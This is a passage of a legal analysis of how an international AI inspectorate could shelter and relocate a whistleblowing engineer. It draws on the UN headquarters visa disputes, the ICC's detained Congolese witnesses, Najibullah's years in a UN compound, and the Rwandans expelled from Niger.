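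At the ICC, a witness's privileges end fifteen days after the court stops requiring the witness's presence, provided the witness had "an opportunity to leave" in that time. A lawyer could argue that someone whom no safe country will admit has had no such opportunity. The drafters were probably thinking of illness or cancelled flights, and a court might well reject the argument. Even if the argument succeeded, it would only prolong the witness's privileges and would not give the witness a residence permit.

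The Congolese prisoners who testified in The Hague and then asked for asylum had already passed this point. Another Congolese prisoner, Bède Djokaba Lambi Longa, came to testify in the trial of the militia leader Thomas Lubanga. According to the International Justice Monitor's *European Court of Human Rights Dismisses Petition by ICC Witness* (2012), he complained that his detention on Dutch soil was unlawful and that he had no chance to seek release. In *Djokaba Lambi Longa v. the Netherlands* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights dismissed his application, reasoning that he was in the ICC's custody under its arrangements with Congo and that being on Dutch territory did not by itself make the Netherlands responsible for his detention.

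The Hague Court of Appeal followed that ruling in December 2012 in the other three witnesses' case. According to the SHARES Project's *Witnesses in ICC Detention Centre not within the jurisdiction of the Netherlands* (2013), it held that the Dutch state did not have to take them over from the ICC. An earlier Dutch ruling had taken a broader view of the state's responsibility. *The relationship between the International Criminal Court and its host state* defends that view and argues that the European court set the threshold for Dutch jurisdiction too high.

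The engineer would be better off in one respect than the witnesses, who were prisoners in an international court's detention centre. The engineer would probably be living freely in a hotel or flat in B, so B could not plausibly deny that the engineer was within its jurisdiction. B would have to respect non-refoulement and consider an asylum claim, though the headquarters agreement would add little to those duties once the interviews were over.

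### The refusal of Arafat's visa

In November 1988 Yasser Arafat, chairman of the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO), asked for a US visa to speak in the General Assembly's debate on Palestine. The Assembly had invited the PLO in 1974 to take part as an observer, not as a state delegation. In January 1987 the US Secretary of State, George Shultz, had described the PLO's observers as "invitees" under the headquarters agreement, whom the United States had to admit for their official functions. Arafat's request therefore tested much the same promise that the engineer would rely on.

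Shultz refused the visa on 26 November. He said that parts of the PLO had carried out terrorism against Americans and others, and that Arafat knew of and condoned it. The government based its legal argument on Public Law 357, the 1947 act in which Congress approved the headquarters agreement. Under section 6 of the act, nothing in the agreement weakens the right of the United States to safeguard its security, or to control completely the entry of foreigners into any territory other than the headquarters district, its immediate vicinity and the routes needed to reach them.

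The United States could add that the UN knew about this condition from the start, because the Secretary-General's 1947 report reproduced the act in its annexes. On the American reading, the exception for the district limits only the right to control entry, while the right to safeguard security applies everywhere.

The UN's lawyers had rejected this reading decades earlier. In the United Nations' *Status of Headquarters* (1953), they advised Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld after the United States had refused visas to representatives of non-governmental organizations. They were willing to help control people whose visas confined them to the headquarters district and its vicinity, but they did not accept that the United States could keep out people who were entitled to come, because it could then revoke any other UN right on similar grounds. In 1988 the UN's Legal Counsel, Carl-August Fleischhauer,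 likewise told the Assembly's legal committee that the agreement contained no security exception and that the United States had to grant Arafat the visa.

The UN had the stronger case. The agreement leaves the United States in control of entry except where earlier clauses, including Section 11, provide otherwise. Confining a visitor to a few blocks of Manhattan would also have met most security concerns. But the United States controlled the visa and did not give Arafat one.

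On 30 November the Assembly voted 151 to 2, with Britain abstaining, to deplore the refusal. The United States did not reverse its decision, so the Assembly moved the debate to Geneva, where Arafat spoke on 13 December.

### The Palestinian and Iranian visas of 2025 and 2026

In August 2025 the State Department refused or revoked visas for Palestinian officials, including President Mahmoud Abbas, ahead of the Assembly's annual meeting of world leaders. It exempted the Palestinian mission to the UN. This time the Assembly did not move the meeting, but voted 145 to 5 to let Abbas speak by video.

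The United States refused the visas again in September 2026. According to *Trump administration again denies visas for Palestinian delegation* (Lee, 2026), the State Department said it did so because Palestinian officials had broken commitments to seek peace with Israel, pursued cases at the International Court of Justice and the ICC, and kept paying stipends to the families of prisoners convicted of attacks on Israelis. The department said it was extending existing sanctions under American law.

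These grounds are harder to reconcile with the agreement than those of 1988. Shultz relied on a threat to security, whereas the 2026 statement gives recourse to international courts as a reason for a visa ban. If B could refuse a visa because someone had complained to an international body, it could refuse the engineer for the report that made the engineer useful. The IAEA's agreement partly prevents this, because Austria may not refuse entry over anything a person did in an official capacity for the IAEA. But that clause would not cover someone who contacted the inspectors before they had issued an invitation.

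Secretary-General António Guterres said through a spokesman that he deeply regretted the 2026 US visa refusal and that all delegations must be able to participate fully, according to Al-Monitor's *UN chief 'deeply regrets' US visa refusal to Abbas for annual meeting* (2026). Raw Story's *UN rebukes ‘indefensible’ Trump admin move on world stage with near-unanimous vote* (2026) reported that the Assembly rebuked the United States almost unanimously. Palestinian diplomats already accredited to the UN could still attend, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration again denies visas for Palestinian delegation* (2026).

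The diplomats already in New York stayed, but Abbas could not get in. Someone like the engineer would therefore do better to reach B before the dispute with A becomes public. To remove the engineer after admission, B has to start proceedings and consult the inspectorate, but it can keep out an applicant abroad by not issuing a visa.

The United States has also refused visas to people from governments it is in conflict with. In 2014 it refused one to Hamid Aboutalebi, Iran's choice for UN ambassador, because of his link to the students who seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979. In 2020 it kept Iran's foreign minister from a Security Council meeting. *US refuses visas for Iran UN delegation members* (Oduah, 2026) cites Iranian state media reports that in September 2026 it refused visas to members of President Masoud Pezeshkian's delegation, including his communications team. If a host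 country will refuse visas to a president's staff, an unknown engineer with no government to protest should not rely on the agreement's wording alone.

### What can an organization do about a refusal?

Under the New York headquarters agreement, a tribunal of three arbitrators decides disputes that the UN and the United States cannot settle, and either side can seek an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice on a legal question. The UN tried to use this procedure earlier in 1988, after Congress passed a law to close the PLO's observer mission. In April the court unanimously advised that the United States was obliged to arbitrate, but the United States never did. In June a federal judge in New York ruled that the law did not apply to the mission, and the mission stayed open.

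That ruling kept an existing office open. American courts rarely review a consul's decision to refuse a visa, so an invited person who is still abroad is unlikely to get similar help.

Arbitration would also be slow. Under the OPCW agreement, if the Netherlands fails to appoint an arbitrator within two months, the OPCW can ask the president of the International Court of Justice to appoint one. The two arbitrators then have two months to agree on a third. The engineer could spend four months in hiding before the tribunal had all its members. Austria's agreement with the IAEA is weaker because it provides no remedy if the foreign minister never appoints an arbitrator.

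The UN has usually preferred practical solutions, such as the move to Geneva in 1988 and the video in 2025. An inspectorate could likewise interview the engineer by video or in another country. This protects its investigation, but it may leave the engineer in A, or stranded somewhere on a tourist visa. The inspectorate might then have less reason to press for the engineer's admission, because it would already have the evidence.

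### What could a better agreement add?

B could promise the engineer residence until another state takes them in. The Netherlands already accepts a similar duty in its headquarters agreement with the ICC. If no other state will imprison someone the court has sentenced, the Netherlands provides a prison place while the court keeps looking. The same agreement gives witnesses fifteen days to leave. Given the duty toward prisoners, it would be reasonable to ask B to house the engineer as a last resort, particularly if the inspectorate paid the rent.

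The clause should name reporters and their families as a separate class. It should give them permission to work and a residence card that looks like those of the inspectorate's staff. The OPCW and ICC agreements already let officials' relatives work in the Netherlands. The clause should also require B to readmit a reporter whose resettlement elsewhere fails, because Tanzania refused to take back Rwandans whom a UN tribunal had sent to Niger.

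B should be able to remove the reporter only if there is a serious danger to B's security, and only after a hearing at which the inspectorate can speak. B should never be able to send the reporter to A, and the reporter should be able to stay until any arbitration ends. The OPCW's arrangement with the Netherlands is a precedent for protecting the organization's position in the meantime. If the two disagree about whether an OPCW rule can override Dutch law inside the headquarters, the OPCW's rule applies until the tribunal decides.

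The existing agreements require organizations to notify the host of the people they cover, which is reasonable for diplomats. But the inspectorate should give reporters' names only to a small, vetted office in B's government. If B's ordinary visa staff could search the list, A might be able to get the names by bribing just one of them.

An organization with an existing agreement could add such a clause without renegotiating the whole text. The OPCW and the Netherlands can amend their agreement by exchanging diplomatic notes, and the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs used a note to propose a definition and registration rules for OPCW interns. A new inspectorate would do better to settle the clause before it chooses its seat, when several governments may be competing to host it.

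B would have good reason to hesitate, because it could become the permanent home of everyone whom other states decline to take. If B were the Netherlands, it might also have to offer similar terms to the OPCW and the ICC, whose agreements with it entitle them to any comparable but more favourable treatment that it later gives another organization. Austria made a similar promise to the IAEA. A narrow definition of reporters and a limit on their number would help here too, but B would probably still want other states to promise places for reporters before it signed.

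## Can an organization shelter or hold a person on its own premises?

If the engineer reaches the inspectorate's building in state B, B's police normally may not follow the engineer inside. That could save the engineer's life on the first night, but it does not give the engineer a right to live in B, and the engineer may have no safe way to leave. To stop someone from leaving, the inspectorate would need a power to detain, which states have given to international courts but not to weapons inspectorates.

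### Shelter, restricted accommodation and detention

People use "custody" for three situations. In voluntary shelter, a person stays in a building because it is safer than the street, and can leave at any time. In protective accommodation, the person accepts restrictions, such as a curfew, or a ban on phoning home because a careless call could reveal the address. In detention, guards stop the person from leaving.

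Witnesses sign an agreement with the ICC's registry before they join the court's protection programme. The judges must also seek a person's consent, whenever possible, before they order a protective measure.

A person who has agreed in writing to stay may still be deprived of liberty. The European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against European states, looks at how the person lives. In *Guzzardi v. Italy* (1980), it found that Italy had deprived a suspected mafioso of his liberty by confining him to a small part of an island for sixteen months, although he was not in a cell. In an earlier case, the court held that Belgian vagrants who had given themselves up to the police were still entitled to have a judge review their detention.

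*Amuur v. France* (1996) is closer to the engineer's situation. France held Somali asylum seekers at a Paris airport for twenty days and argued that they were free to fly somewhere else. The judges found that this freedom was only theoretical if no other country offering comparable protection would take them. These rulings bind states, not an inspectorate, but they suggest that if the engineer can leave the compound only by returning to A, the inspectorate should not call the stay voluntary just because the gate is unlocked.

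### Inviolable premises and the refuge clause

Under the United Nations headquarters agreement, the headquarters district in Manhattan is inviolable, so American officials may not enter it on duty without the Secretary-General's consent. The district is still American territory, where American law generally applies, and American courts can try someone for a theft committed there.

Section 9 states that the UN "shall prevent the headquarters district from becoming a refuge" for people who are avoiding arrest under American law, wanted by the American government for extradition, or trying to avoid being served with court papers. The IAEA's agreement with Austria and the ICC's agreement with the Netherlands contain similar clauses.

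A refuge clause of this kind would not stop the inspectorate from sheltering the engineer against kidnappers sent by A, because B would not want to arrest the engineer. If A requested extradition and B agreed, the inspectorate would have to stop sheltering the engineer. B's police would still need consent to enter, so if the inspectorate refused to cooperate, B's remedy under an agreement like the UN's would be arbitration.

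The New York clause also preserves the immunities in the UN's 1946 convention and the travel rights of invited visitors. An expert on mission who is immune from arrest is therefore not a fugitive under the clause, but an invited visitor without that immunity could be.

The UN decides who may enter its headquarters district and stay there, but the United States generally decides who may enter and live in the country. Under an agreement like this, the engineer could be allowed to stay on the inspectorate's premises but be in the host country illegally on leaving them.

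The agreement also limits what UN guards can do. The UN may expel people from the district, and American police must help remove them if the Secretary-General asks. But anyone who breaks the UN's rules there can be detained only under laws or regulations adopted by the American authorities.

A secret safe house would be harder to protect than a headquarters. Other buildings can be added to the New York headquarters district only through a further agreement with the American authorities. If the inspectorate wanted B to treat a safe house as inviolable, it would have to give someone in B's government the address.

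Inviolability also depends on armed people respecting it. In October 2025 the International Court of Justice advised that Israel had to respect the inviolability of UN premises in the occupied Palestinian territory. By then, hundreds of displaced people had died while sheltering in UN schools and other buildings in Gaza. Völkerrechtsblog's *The UN in the Line of Fire* identifies the UN Charter and the 1946 convention as the core of the legal framework for this inviolability.

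### Why a safe building may have no safe exit

Embassies have had the same problem for much longer. In January 1949 Víctor Raúl Haya de la Torre, a Peruvian opposition leader wanted over a failed rebellion, took refuge in Colombia's embassy in Lima. Colombia granted him asylum and asked Peru to let him leave the country. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1950 that Peru had no duty to do so. In 1951 it added that the asylum should end but Colombia did not have to hand him over. He left in 1954, after the two governments reached a settlement.

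A host can also withdraw its protection. Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, lived in Ecuador's embassy in London from June 2012. British police could not enter, but they would have arrested him if he had left. In April 2019 a new Ecuadorian government withdrew his asylum and invited the police in. The head of an inspectorate could do the same to the engineer if A persuaded enough member states to threaten the budget.

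Outside Latin America, states have never agreed on a general right to grant asylum in embassies. In 1974 the UN General Assembly asked governments for their views, but no general treaty followed. The United Nations' *Question of Diplomatic Asylum* reports that the Council of Europe and AALCO's predecessor said they had never dealt with the subject. An international organization has an even weaker claim to such a right if it has promised its host not to shelter fugitives. Neither the New York agreement nor the 1946 convention gives the UN the power to grant asylum.

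### Najibullah's four years in a UN compound

Mohammad Najibullah, Afghanistan's last communist president, had agreed to resign and leave the country under a UN plan to end the civil war. After midnight on 16 April 1992, a convoy of UN cars took him to Kabul airport, but soldiers who had once been loyal to him turned him back (The Independent, 1996). He took refuge in a UN compound.

He stayed there for almost four and a half years. His brother joined him, while his wife and three daughters lived abroad. The UN kept trying to get him safe passage, but the factions fighting over Kabul would not let him go. A writer who began working in Afghanistan in 1993 described him in the Virginia Quarterly Review as the "putative 'guest'" of the UN's special representative. The Independent reported that after three and a half years he was still calculating his chances of getting out alive.

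On 26 September 1996 the Taliban closed in on Kabul, and Najibullah could hear their artillery from the compound. Ahmed Rashid writes in *Taliban* (2000) that the compound's Afghan guards fled and that Najibullah sent a last appeal to the UN's office in Islamabad. Ahmad Shah Massoud, whose forces were retreating, had offered to take him along, but he had refused. That night Taliban fighters took him out of the compound, killed him and his brother, and hung their bodies in the street.

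His daughter, Muska Najibullah, recalls in *My father was brutally killed by the Taliban* (2021) that she was ecstatic when she first heard he had left the compound, because she thought he was coming to join his family.

The shelter protected Najibullah for four years in a city full of his enemies, who could easily have stormed the building. But the UN had taken him in for a flight that was supposed to leave the same night, and it had no other way to get him out. When a new force took the city, his safety depended on its men, who had made no promises to the UN.

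### The evacuation from Dili

People who sheltered in the UN compound in Dili in September 1999 fared better. East Timor, which Indonesia had occupied since 1975, had just voted for independence in a UN-organized ballot. Militias backed by the Indonesian army began killing people and burning the town. Families hiding in the school next door climbed over the razor wire into the compound, and soon about 1,500 people were sheltering there.

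UN headquarters decided on 8 September to evacuate the staff. Many objected to leaving the Timorese behind, and Ian Martin, the head of the mission, obtained a delay. In *Self-Determination in East Timor* (2001), Martin writes that dozens of staff volunteered to stay. Indonesia then agreed to let the Timorese leave, and Australia agreed to admit them temporarily. On 14 September, Australian aircraft flew them to Darwin, and most of them went home within months.

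The compound's walls would not have stopped a determined attack. The foreign staff who stayed probably made an attack riskier for Indonesia, which was already under heavy international pressure. Unlike Najibullah, the Timorese also had a state ready to receive them and permission to leave from the government that controlled the airport. The engineer would need only one seat on a plane, but the danger to one person is unlikely to put as much pressure on A as the danger to 1,500 people put on Indonesia.

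When civil war broke out in South Sudan in December 2013, UN peacekeepers opened their bases to civilians. More than 200,000 people were living there at the peak. This probably saved many of their lives, although armed men broke into bases at Akobo, Bor and Malakal and killed dozens.

The peacekeepers in South Sudan also ended up running small jails. Some residents committed serious crimes, and the UN locked up suspects but had no court to try them. Some stayed locked up for months because they might face torture or execution if the UN handed them to the government, or might attack other residents if it released them. An inspectorate that housed even a few reporters and their relatives would need B's agreement on what happens if one of them assaults another.

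### Why international courts can run detention units

The ICC's detention centre is inside a Dutch prison complex at Scheveningen, in The Hague, but it operates under the ICC's authority. The court's founding treaty, the Rome Statute, lets its judges order the arrest and detention of suspects. Under Dutch legislation, Dutch law does not apply to detention that the ICC orders on its own premises. Dutch guards drive the prisoners to and from the airport at the court's request.

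The court can also ask a state to transfer a prisoner to it temporarily as a witness. Article 93(7) of the Rome Statute requires the prisoner's free and informed consent and the state's agreement. The prisoner must remain in custody, and the court must return the prisoner "without delay" once the transfer has served its purpose.

The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had more detailed rules for witnesses transferred temporarily from detention in their home state. A judge had to set the length of the stay, and the transfer could not prolong the detention that the home state had planned. If the home state ordered the witness's release during the stay, the order took effect immediately.

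The European Court of Human Rights reasoned in 2012 that any criminal tribunal must be able to secure the attendance of witnesses, and that this implies a power to keep them in custody. The argument makes sense for a court holding a trial but is much weaker for an inspectorate, which can read documents, visit a prisoner in a cell or ask questions by video. An inspectorate should not assume that it has an implied power to detain people.

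Even a court with a clear power to detain may need a state's help to release someone. In 2009 ICC judges granted conditional release to Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician awaiting trial. The appeals judges reversed the decision because it specified neither the conditions nor a state willing to accept him.

### The Congolese witnesses whom nobody would release

Floribert Njabu, Sharif Manda and Pierre-Célestin Mbodina, the three Congolese witnesses who asked the Netherlands for asylum, had spent years in prison in Kinshasa without trial. In March 2011 Congo temporarily transferred them to the ICC to testify for the defence of Germain Katanga and Mathieu Ngudjolo, who were on trial over a massacre. The witnesses implicated Congo's president, Joseph Kabila, in the crimes. They finished testifying on 3 May and applied for asylum nine days later.

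In June 2011 the ICC's trial judges decided not to send the men back yet and to keep them in the ICC's detention centre, because the men could not pursue their asylum claims from a prison in Kinshasa. Congo then gave assurances about their safety. As Pulvirenti describes, these included specially trained guards, confidential visits from ICC staff twice a week and an ICC observer at any trial. In August the judges found that these assurances met the court's duty to protect witnesses, but that the court still could not return the men while their asylum claims were pending.

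The Dutch government would consider the claims but would not take the men into its own custody. It pointed out that it had no part in the ICC's agreement with Congo, and denied that the agreement could oblige it to accept foreigners without papers. In a parallel case, it nevertheless told the ICC that it "requires the detained witness to remain" in the court's detention centre during the asylum proceedings.

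That case concerned Bède Djokaba Lambi Longa, the Congolese prisoner who had testified in Thomas Lubanga's trial. The judges were stricter and would delay his return only if the Dutch authorities took custody of him. When the Dutch authorities declined, the judges ordered the registry to send him back once he was fit to travel. He was still in the detention centre in September 2012, when he withdrew his asylum request.

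Courts in three legal systems ruled on the four men's situation.

| Date | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| June 2011 | ICC trial judges | The three men stay in ICC detention for the time being |
| December 2011 | Regional Court of The Hague | The Dutch minister must decide the three asylum claims within six months |
| March 2012 | Dutch Council of State | Dutch immigration courts cannot review Longa's detention |
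| September 2012 | Regional Court of The Hague | The three men's detention is unlawful, and the state must consult the ICC about ending it |
| October 2012 | European Court of Human Rights | Longa's detention is outside Dutch jurisdiction |
| December 2012 | Hague Court of Appeal | The Netherlands need not take over the three men |
| October 2013 | ICC trial judges | They are not competent to consider the three men's request for release |
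| January 2014 | ICC appeals judges | The ICC must return the three men after consulting the Netherlands |
| April 2014 | Dutch Supreme Court | The three men may remain in ICC detention until the asylum decision |
| June 2014 | Dutch Council of State | The three men do not qualify for asylum |

As a Dutch judge described the problem in a September 2012 ruling, the ICC wanted to return the men but could not, and Congo could not end their detention in The Hague either. The men had no prospect of release or of a trial within a reasonable time, and it was unclear whether any court could review their detention. The judge concluded that only the Netherlands could break the deadlock and gave the government four weeks to start talks with the ICC.

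Two weeks later the European Court of Human Rights dismissed Longa's application, finding that the ICC's agreement with Congo left no "legal vacuum". It also found that agreeing to examine his asylum request did not oblige the Netherlands to review his detention. The court noted that the ICC's judges could order special measures to protect witnesses' rights.

Under this reasoning, the detention had a legal basis, but there was no guarantee that a judge could end it. The weakness became clear a year later, when the ICC's trial judges held that they could not consider the other three men's request for release.

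In January 2014 the appeals judges of the International Criminal Court (ICC) intervened on their own initiative. Their *Order on the implementation of the cooperation agreement* (2014) held that the three men's custody had served its purpose once they testified in May 2011. The court could detain people only in connection with its own proceedings, and could not serve as "an administrative detention unit for asylum seekers". The judges also worried that states would stop lending prisoners if the court failed to return them. They ordered the registrar to give the Netherlands a chance to act and then send the men back. One of the five judges, Sang-Hyun Song, dissented.

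*Getuige bij het Strafhof of asielzoeker in Nederland* (Raspe, 2014) reports that the Dutch Supreme Court ruled on 4 April. An English post on the same blog reports that the ICC could hold the men until a decision on asylum. The ICC's appeals judges had already rejected that arrangement.

On 4 June the Dutch authorities took custody of the men, three years and a month after they finished testifying. The International Criminal Court's *ICC transfers three detained witnesses to Dutch custody* (2014) reported that Congo had guaranteed that they would not face the death penalty. Later that month the Council of State refused them asylum because it suspected them of involvement in grave international crimes. It also overruled a lower court and found that their human rights would not be at risk in Congo.

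The European Court of Human Rights declined to suspend their removal, according to the International Justice Monitor's *Witnesses Returned to DRC*. Human Rights Watch's *Out of Sight Should Not Be Out of Mind* (2014) reports that the Dutch flew them to Kinshasa on 6 July and that they went straight to prison. Human Rights Watch had asked the Dutch government to wait until it was satisfied that they would get a fair trial. By December 2015 all three faced charges alongside Katanga in Congo's High Military Court, whose decisions they could not appeal, according to Human Rights Watch's *DR Congo* (2015).

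The Council of State may have been right about asylum, since refugee law excludes people suspected of such crimes. But that does not justify three years in a detention centre while governments and judges argued over who was responsible. The engineer probably would not face this exclusion, but could face the same argument over responsibility.

### What an inspectorate would need before holding anyone

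In Radio Netherlands' *ICC detention centre* (2013), one of the men's lawyers said that the drafters of the ICC's agreement with the Netherlands had never thought of witnesses like these. The founders of an AI inspectorate can foresee such cases, so they should give it the power to offer shelter but normally no power to detain. If a reporter in B is suspected of a crime, B's police and courts can deal with it.

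The hardest exception would be a prisoner sent abroad temporarily for an interview. Suppose A has jailed one of the engineer's colleagues and, under pressure from other states, offers to send the colleague to B to be interviewed. The inspectorate should first try to interview the colleague by video or in the prison. If A could listen in or punish the colleague for the answers, a transfer might be worth arranging.

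The colleague would have to consent after talking to an independent lawyer, who should explain what will happen when the interview ends. Consent to the journey should not count as consent to go back. The rules for reporters in protective accommodation should be in writing, and anyone who wants to leave should be able to do so the same day.

Any detention also needs an end date. Thirty days would be enough for most interviews, and a judge could extend the period once for a stated reason. The requirement to return the Congolese witnesses "without delay" gave them little protection because it did not cover cases where return was legally impossible.

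An inspectorate has no judges, so B's courts should review the detention. The AI treaty would have to waive the inspectorate's immunity for this purpose and require it to obey an order to release the person. B should also agree to admit anyone its courts release, at least until it has decided an asylum claim. Otherwise a judge could declare the detention unlawful and the colleague would still have nowhere to go.

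A would probably object to these terms, since it might never get back a prisoner it lent. The ICC's appeals judges had good reason to worry about this. An inspectorate that insisted on the terms would probably borrow fewer prisoners, but it should insist anyway, because a promise to return everyone would sometimes mean handing an informant to the government they had informed on.

An organization that shelters someone also needs a way for that person to leave. A UN tribunal had to house acquitted Rwandans in Arusha for years because no state would take them, although there was no legal reason to keep them there. The inspectorate should have B's written promise of safe passage to the airport and C's written promise to let the engineer in before the engineer moves into the compound.

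## Do states keep their promises to take in people an organization protects?

On 15 November 2021, Niger agreed with the UN to give permanent residence to Rwandans whom a UN tribunal had acquitted or released, but six weeks later, on 27 December, it ordered them to leave. States seem to have kept their promises better for ICC witnesses and for refugees who were due to move on within months. If the inspectorate wants to send the engineer to state C under a relocation agreement, it needs to know why the Niger agreement failed.

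### Free men without papers in Arusha

The International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda sat in Arusha, Tanzania. It tried people accused of crimes in the 1994 genocide, in which Hutu extremists killed about 800,000 people, mostly Tutsi. The judges acquitted some defendants, and others completed their sentences. These men could leave the tribunal's prison, but they were afraid to return to Rwanda and had no right to live anywhere else.

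Turner (2025), a defence lawyer who represented one of the men, writes in *Let lawyers do their work* that the men applied for visas to join their families abroad, but governments refused or did not reply. Ten people found a country that would take them between 2003 and 2018. The rest lived in a UN safe house in Arusha, where nine remained by late 2021, including five who had been acquitted. André Ntagerura, a former transport minister whom the tribunal acquitted in 2004, had waited longest.

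The tribunal closed in December 2015, and responsibility for the men passed to the International Residual Mechanism for Criminal Tribunals (the Mechanism), a small UN court that finishes the work of the tribunals for Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia. The Security Council mentioned the problem in ten decisions from 2011 onwards and asked states to help. But no state had to take anyone in, because the Mechanism's judges do not read its statute as requiring states to accept people whose trials or sentences have ended.

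### What Niger promised

Niger responded to the Council's appeals near the end of its two-year term as a member. According to IRMCT's *Letter dated 19 January 2022 from the President* (2022), Article 5 of the agreement required Niger to grant the men permanent residence free of charge and issue them identity documents within three months of arrival. The Mechanism promised to pay for their first year of housing and give each man $10,000 to settle in.

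The men had three days to pack. They signed a paper saying that they were moving voluntarily and without pressure from the Mechanism. But Innocent Sagahutu, a former army captain who had served a sentence for his part in the genocide, said that nobody had consulted them. "It's if they were getting rid of us," he told Justice Info for its article *Bitter Christmas in Niger for the international justice stateless*.

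Jérôme Bicamumpaka, a former foreign minister, refused to go to Niger. He was in hospital in Nairobi and said Niger had no specialized hospital to treat him. Canada, where his family had citizenship, had not let him in, but it agreed to receive his remains after he died in May 2022.

The other eight flew to Niamey, Niger's capital, on 5 December 2021. Niger gave them residence permits, renewable each year. They used the permits to buy SIM cards and open bank accounts, which Sagahutu called progress compared with Tanzania.

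### The expulsion order

On 13 December the Mechanism's president, Carmel Agius, told the Security Council about the move. Niger, which was chairing the Council that month, welcomed the agreement. Rwanda's ambassador complained that nobody had informed her government, and said she hoped Niger would stop the men from using its territory for subversive activities.

Shortly before Christmas, Nigerien officials took back the permits, saying they needed correcting. On 27 December the interior minister expelled the men permanently "for diplomatic reasons" and gave them seven days to leave. Armed police surrounded their house. The order did not mention the agreement, and Niger had not warned the Mechanism, which learned of the expulsion from the men's lawyers.

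Many Rwandan exiles believe Rwanda demanded the expulsion. The timing makes this plausible, but nobody has published proof. A Nigerien lawyer for the men told the local courts, without offering evidence, that there was no doubt about Rwanda's role. Niger's government said it was entitled not to disclose its diplomatic reasons.

On 31 December Joseph Masanche, the Mechanism's duty judge in Arusha, ordered Niger to suspend the expulsion. Niger granted thirty days, but only so that the Mechanism could find another country for the men. Niger's courts rejected the men's petitions. In February Niger's lawyers argued that the agreement allowed it to ask the men to leave because they threatened public order and national security. The lawyers also pointed out that Article 11 left disputes to negotiation or to a method both sides accepted, and denied that the Mechanism's judges had any say.

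*Decision on Motions Regarding the Relocation Agreement with Niger* (Masanche, 7 February 2022) found Niger in "flagrant violation" of the agreement. Article 6(3) required Niger to inform the Mechanism's registrar in writing and consult him before acting against a relocated man who broke its laws or threatened public order, and Niger had done neither. The judge wrote that the agreement must not look like "a mere ruse to trick individuals" with the prospect of a new life.

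Niger's better argument was its objection about Article 11, and the judge accepted that the agreement did not expressly provide for judges to intervene. He intervened anyway because Niger had skipped the consultation, diplomacy had produced nothing and the men were in danger. His reading of the agreement was surely right, but Niger did not comply with his ruling.

### Tanzania would not take them back

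The judge therefore ordered the registrar to bring the men back to Arusha until another state accepted them. He relied on the Mechanism's headquarters agreement with Tanzania, which requires Tanzania to facilitate the temporary stay of released people "until their transfer to another State".

Tanzania replied that its obligation had ended when the men were transferred to Niger. This was a reasonable argument on the wording alone. The drafters had provided for people who were waiting to leave, but apparently had not considered that a receiving state might expel them three weeks later. By contrast, the agreement expressly allows convicts to return temporarily to the detention unit in Arusha if a state can no longer hold them for the Mechanism.

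The men's lawyers then relied on another clause, which requires the Mechanism's host states to admit anyone whose presence is required at its seat. They asked for a hearing in The Hague or Arusha with the men present, but the appeals judges refused on 27 May 2022. Peter Robinson, one of the lawyers, told Justice Info for *The punishment of the stateless ICTR "migrants"* that the ruling limited the Mechanism's duty of care to encouraging a diplomatic solution.

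### House arrest and yearly payments

For the first six months, the men left the house only for medical emergencies. A restaurant owner brought food, and a boy ran errands in town. From March 2022, the International Committee of the Red Cross visited them as it visits prisoners, and it paid for Sagahutu's hospital treatment. Sagahutu said he would rather be back in the UN's detention unit.

In October 2022 experts of the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors a treaty on civil and political rights, asked Niger not to deport the men to Rwanda. Niger has not deported them, but it has not returned their papers either. The army officers who overthrew the government in July 2023 kept the police at the men's door.

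The agreement assumed the men would support themselves after a year, which they could not do under guard. According to Turner, they also spent much of their first $10,000 on lawyers in Niger's courts. The judge ordered the Mechanism to pay each man another $10,000 for 2023 and again for 2024, up to $11,500 for 2025, and $12,400 for 2026. A man who lived through all five years would have received up to $53,900, not counting rent. By comparison, the UN pays Senegal and Benin about $500,000 a year to imprison 21 people convicted by the Rwanda tribunal, or nearly $24,000 each.

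### Rwanda's offer and the men's reasons for refusing

Rwanda has repeatedly offered to take the men. In August 2024 its justice ministry promised to receive them as free people, without fear of harm or prosecution for the crimes the tribunal had already dealt with. The ministry pointed out that Rwanda had reintegrated many people convicted of genocide. Rwanda is also the only state obliged to admit the men, because they are its nationals.

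All five men still alive in late 2025 refused. François-Xavier Nzuwonemeye, a former battalion commander whom the tribunal acquitted, said that his name was still on Rwanda's official list of perpetrators. Prosper Mugiraneza, an acquitted former minister, cited hostile statements by officials and the media. Ntagerura argued that the government had never accepted his acquittal. Sagahutu expected to be killed, and Alphonse Nteziryayo, who had served his sentence, said the authorities saw him as an enemy.

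They also objected to the wording of Rwanda's promise, which did not rule out new charges. In a letter to the UN, the men's relatives mentioned "genocide ideology", a crime in Rwanda but not under the tribunal's statute. The men cited rulings about other people, including a 2022 opinion by UN experts on the detention of Paul Rusesabagina, the hotel manager who became a prominent critic of the government.

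### The decision of 21 November 2025

In 2024 the judge asked the men to explain why they could not go to Rwanda, and why the Mechanism should keep paying them if they could. A year later, in *Decision in Relation to the Order to Show Cause* (Masanche, 2025), he gave them one more year. The Mechanism's duty to support them in Niger ends on 31 December 2026.

The judge said that neither the UN nor the Mechanism can compel a state to let anyone in. They could try to enforce agreements that states had already made, but he could grant no further relief on relocation. He found the danger in Rwanda "very general and speculative", because the men relied on reports about the country, other people's cases and selected statements by officials. He also thought international attention would help protect them.

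This reasoning is partly sound. An organization cannot pay people for life just because one state broke a promise, and the UN tribunal had sent genocide cases to Rwanda's courts. The judge did not order anyone to go to Rwanda. If a man agrees to go, the registrar must negotiate with Rwanda for specific guarantees or regular reports. The Mechanism's statute also bars a second trial for anything the tribunal charged.

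The judge was less convincing on the risk of new charges. He was confident that Rwanda would respect its obligations, and said that prosecuting the men for acts the tribunal could have charged would frustrate a solution. That is a reason for Rwanda not to prosecute the men, but it doesn't guarantee that they won't be prosecuted. Their lawyers also worry about the deadline. Ntagerura argued that ending the payments would leave the men destitute and in effect force them to go to Rwanda.

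The judge suggested that the men could apply for asylum in Niger after 2026. They would be asking the government that has confined them since 2021 to protect them. According to Turner, they had already filed asylum requests with UNHCR in Niger in 2022.

State A could similarly promise not to prosecute the engineer for reporting the hidden project and still bring charges over taxes or an old contract. An inspectorate short of money would be tempted to accept the promise.

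### Did the UN ask enough states?

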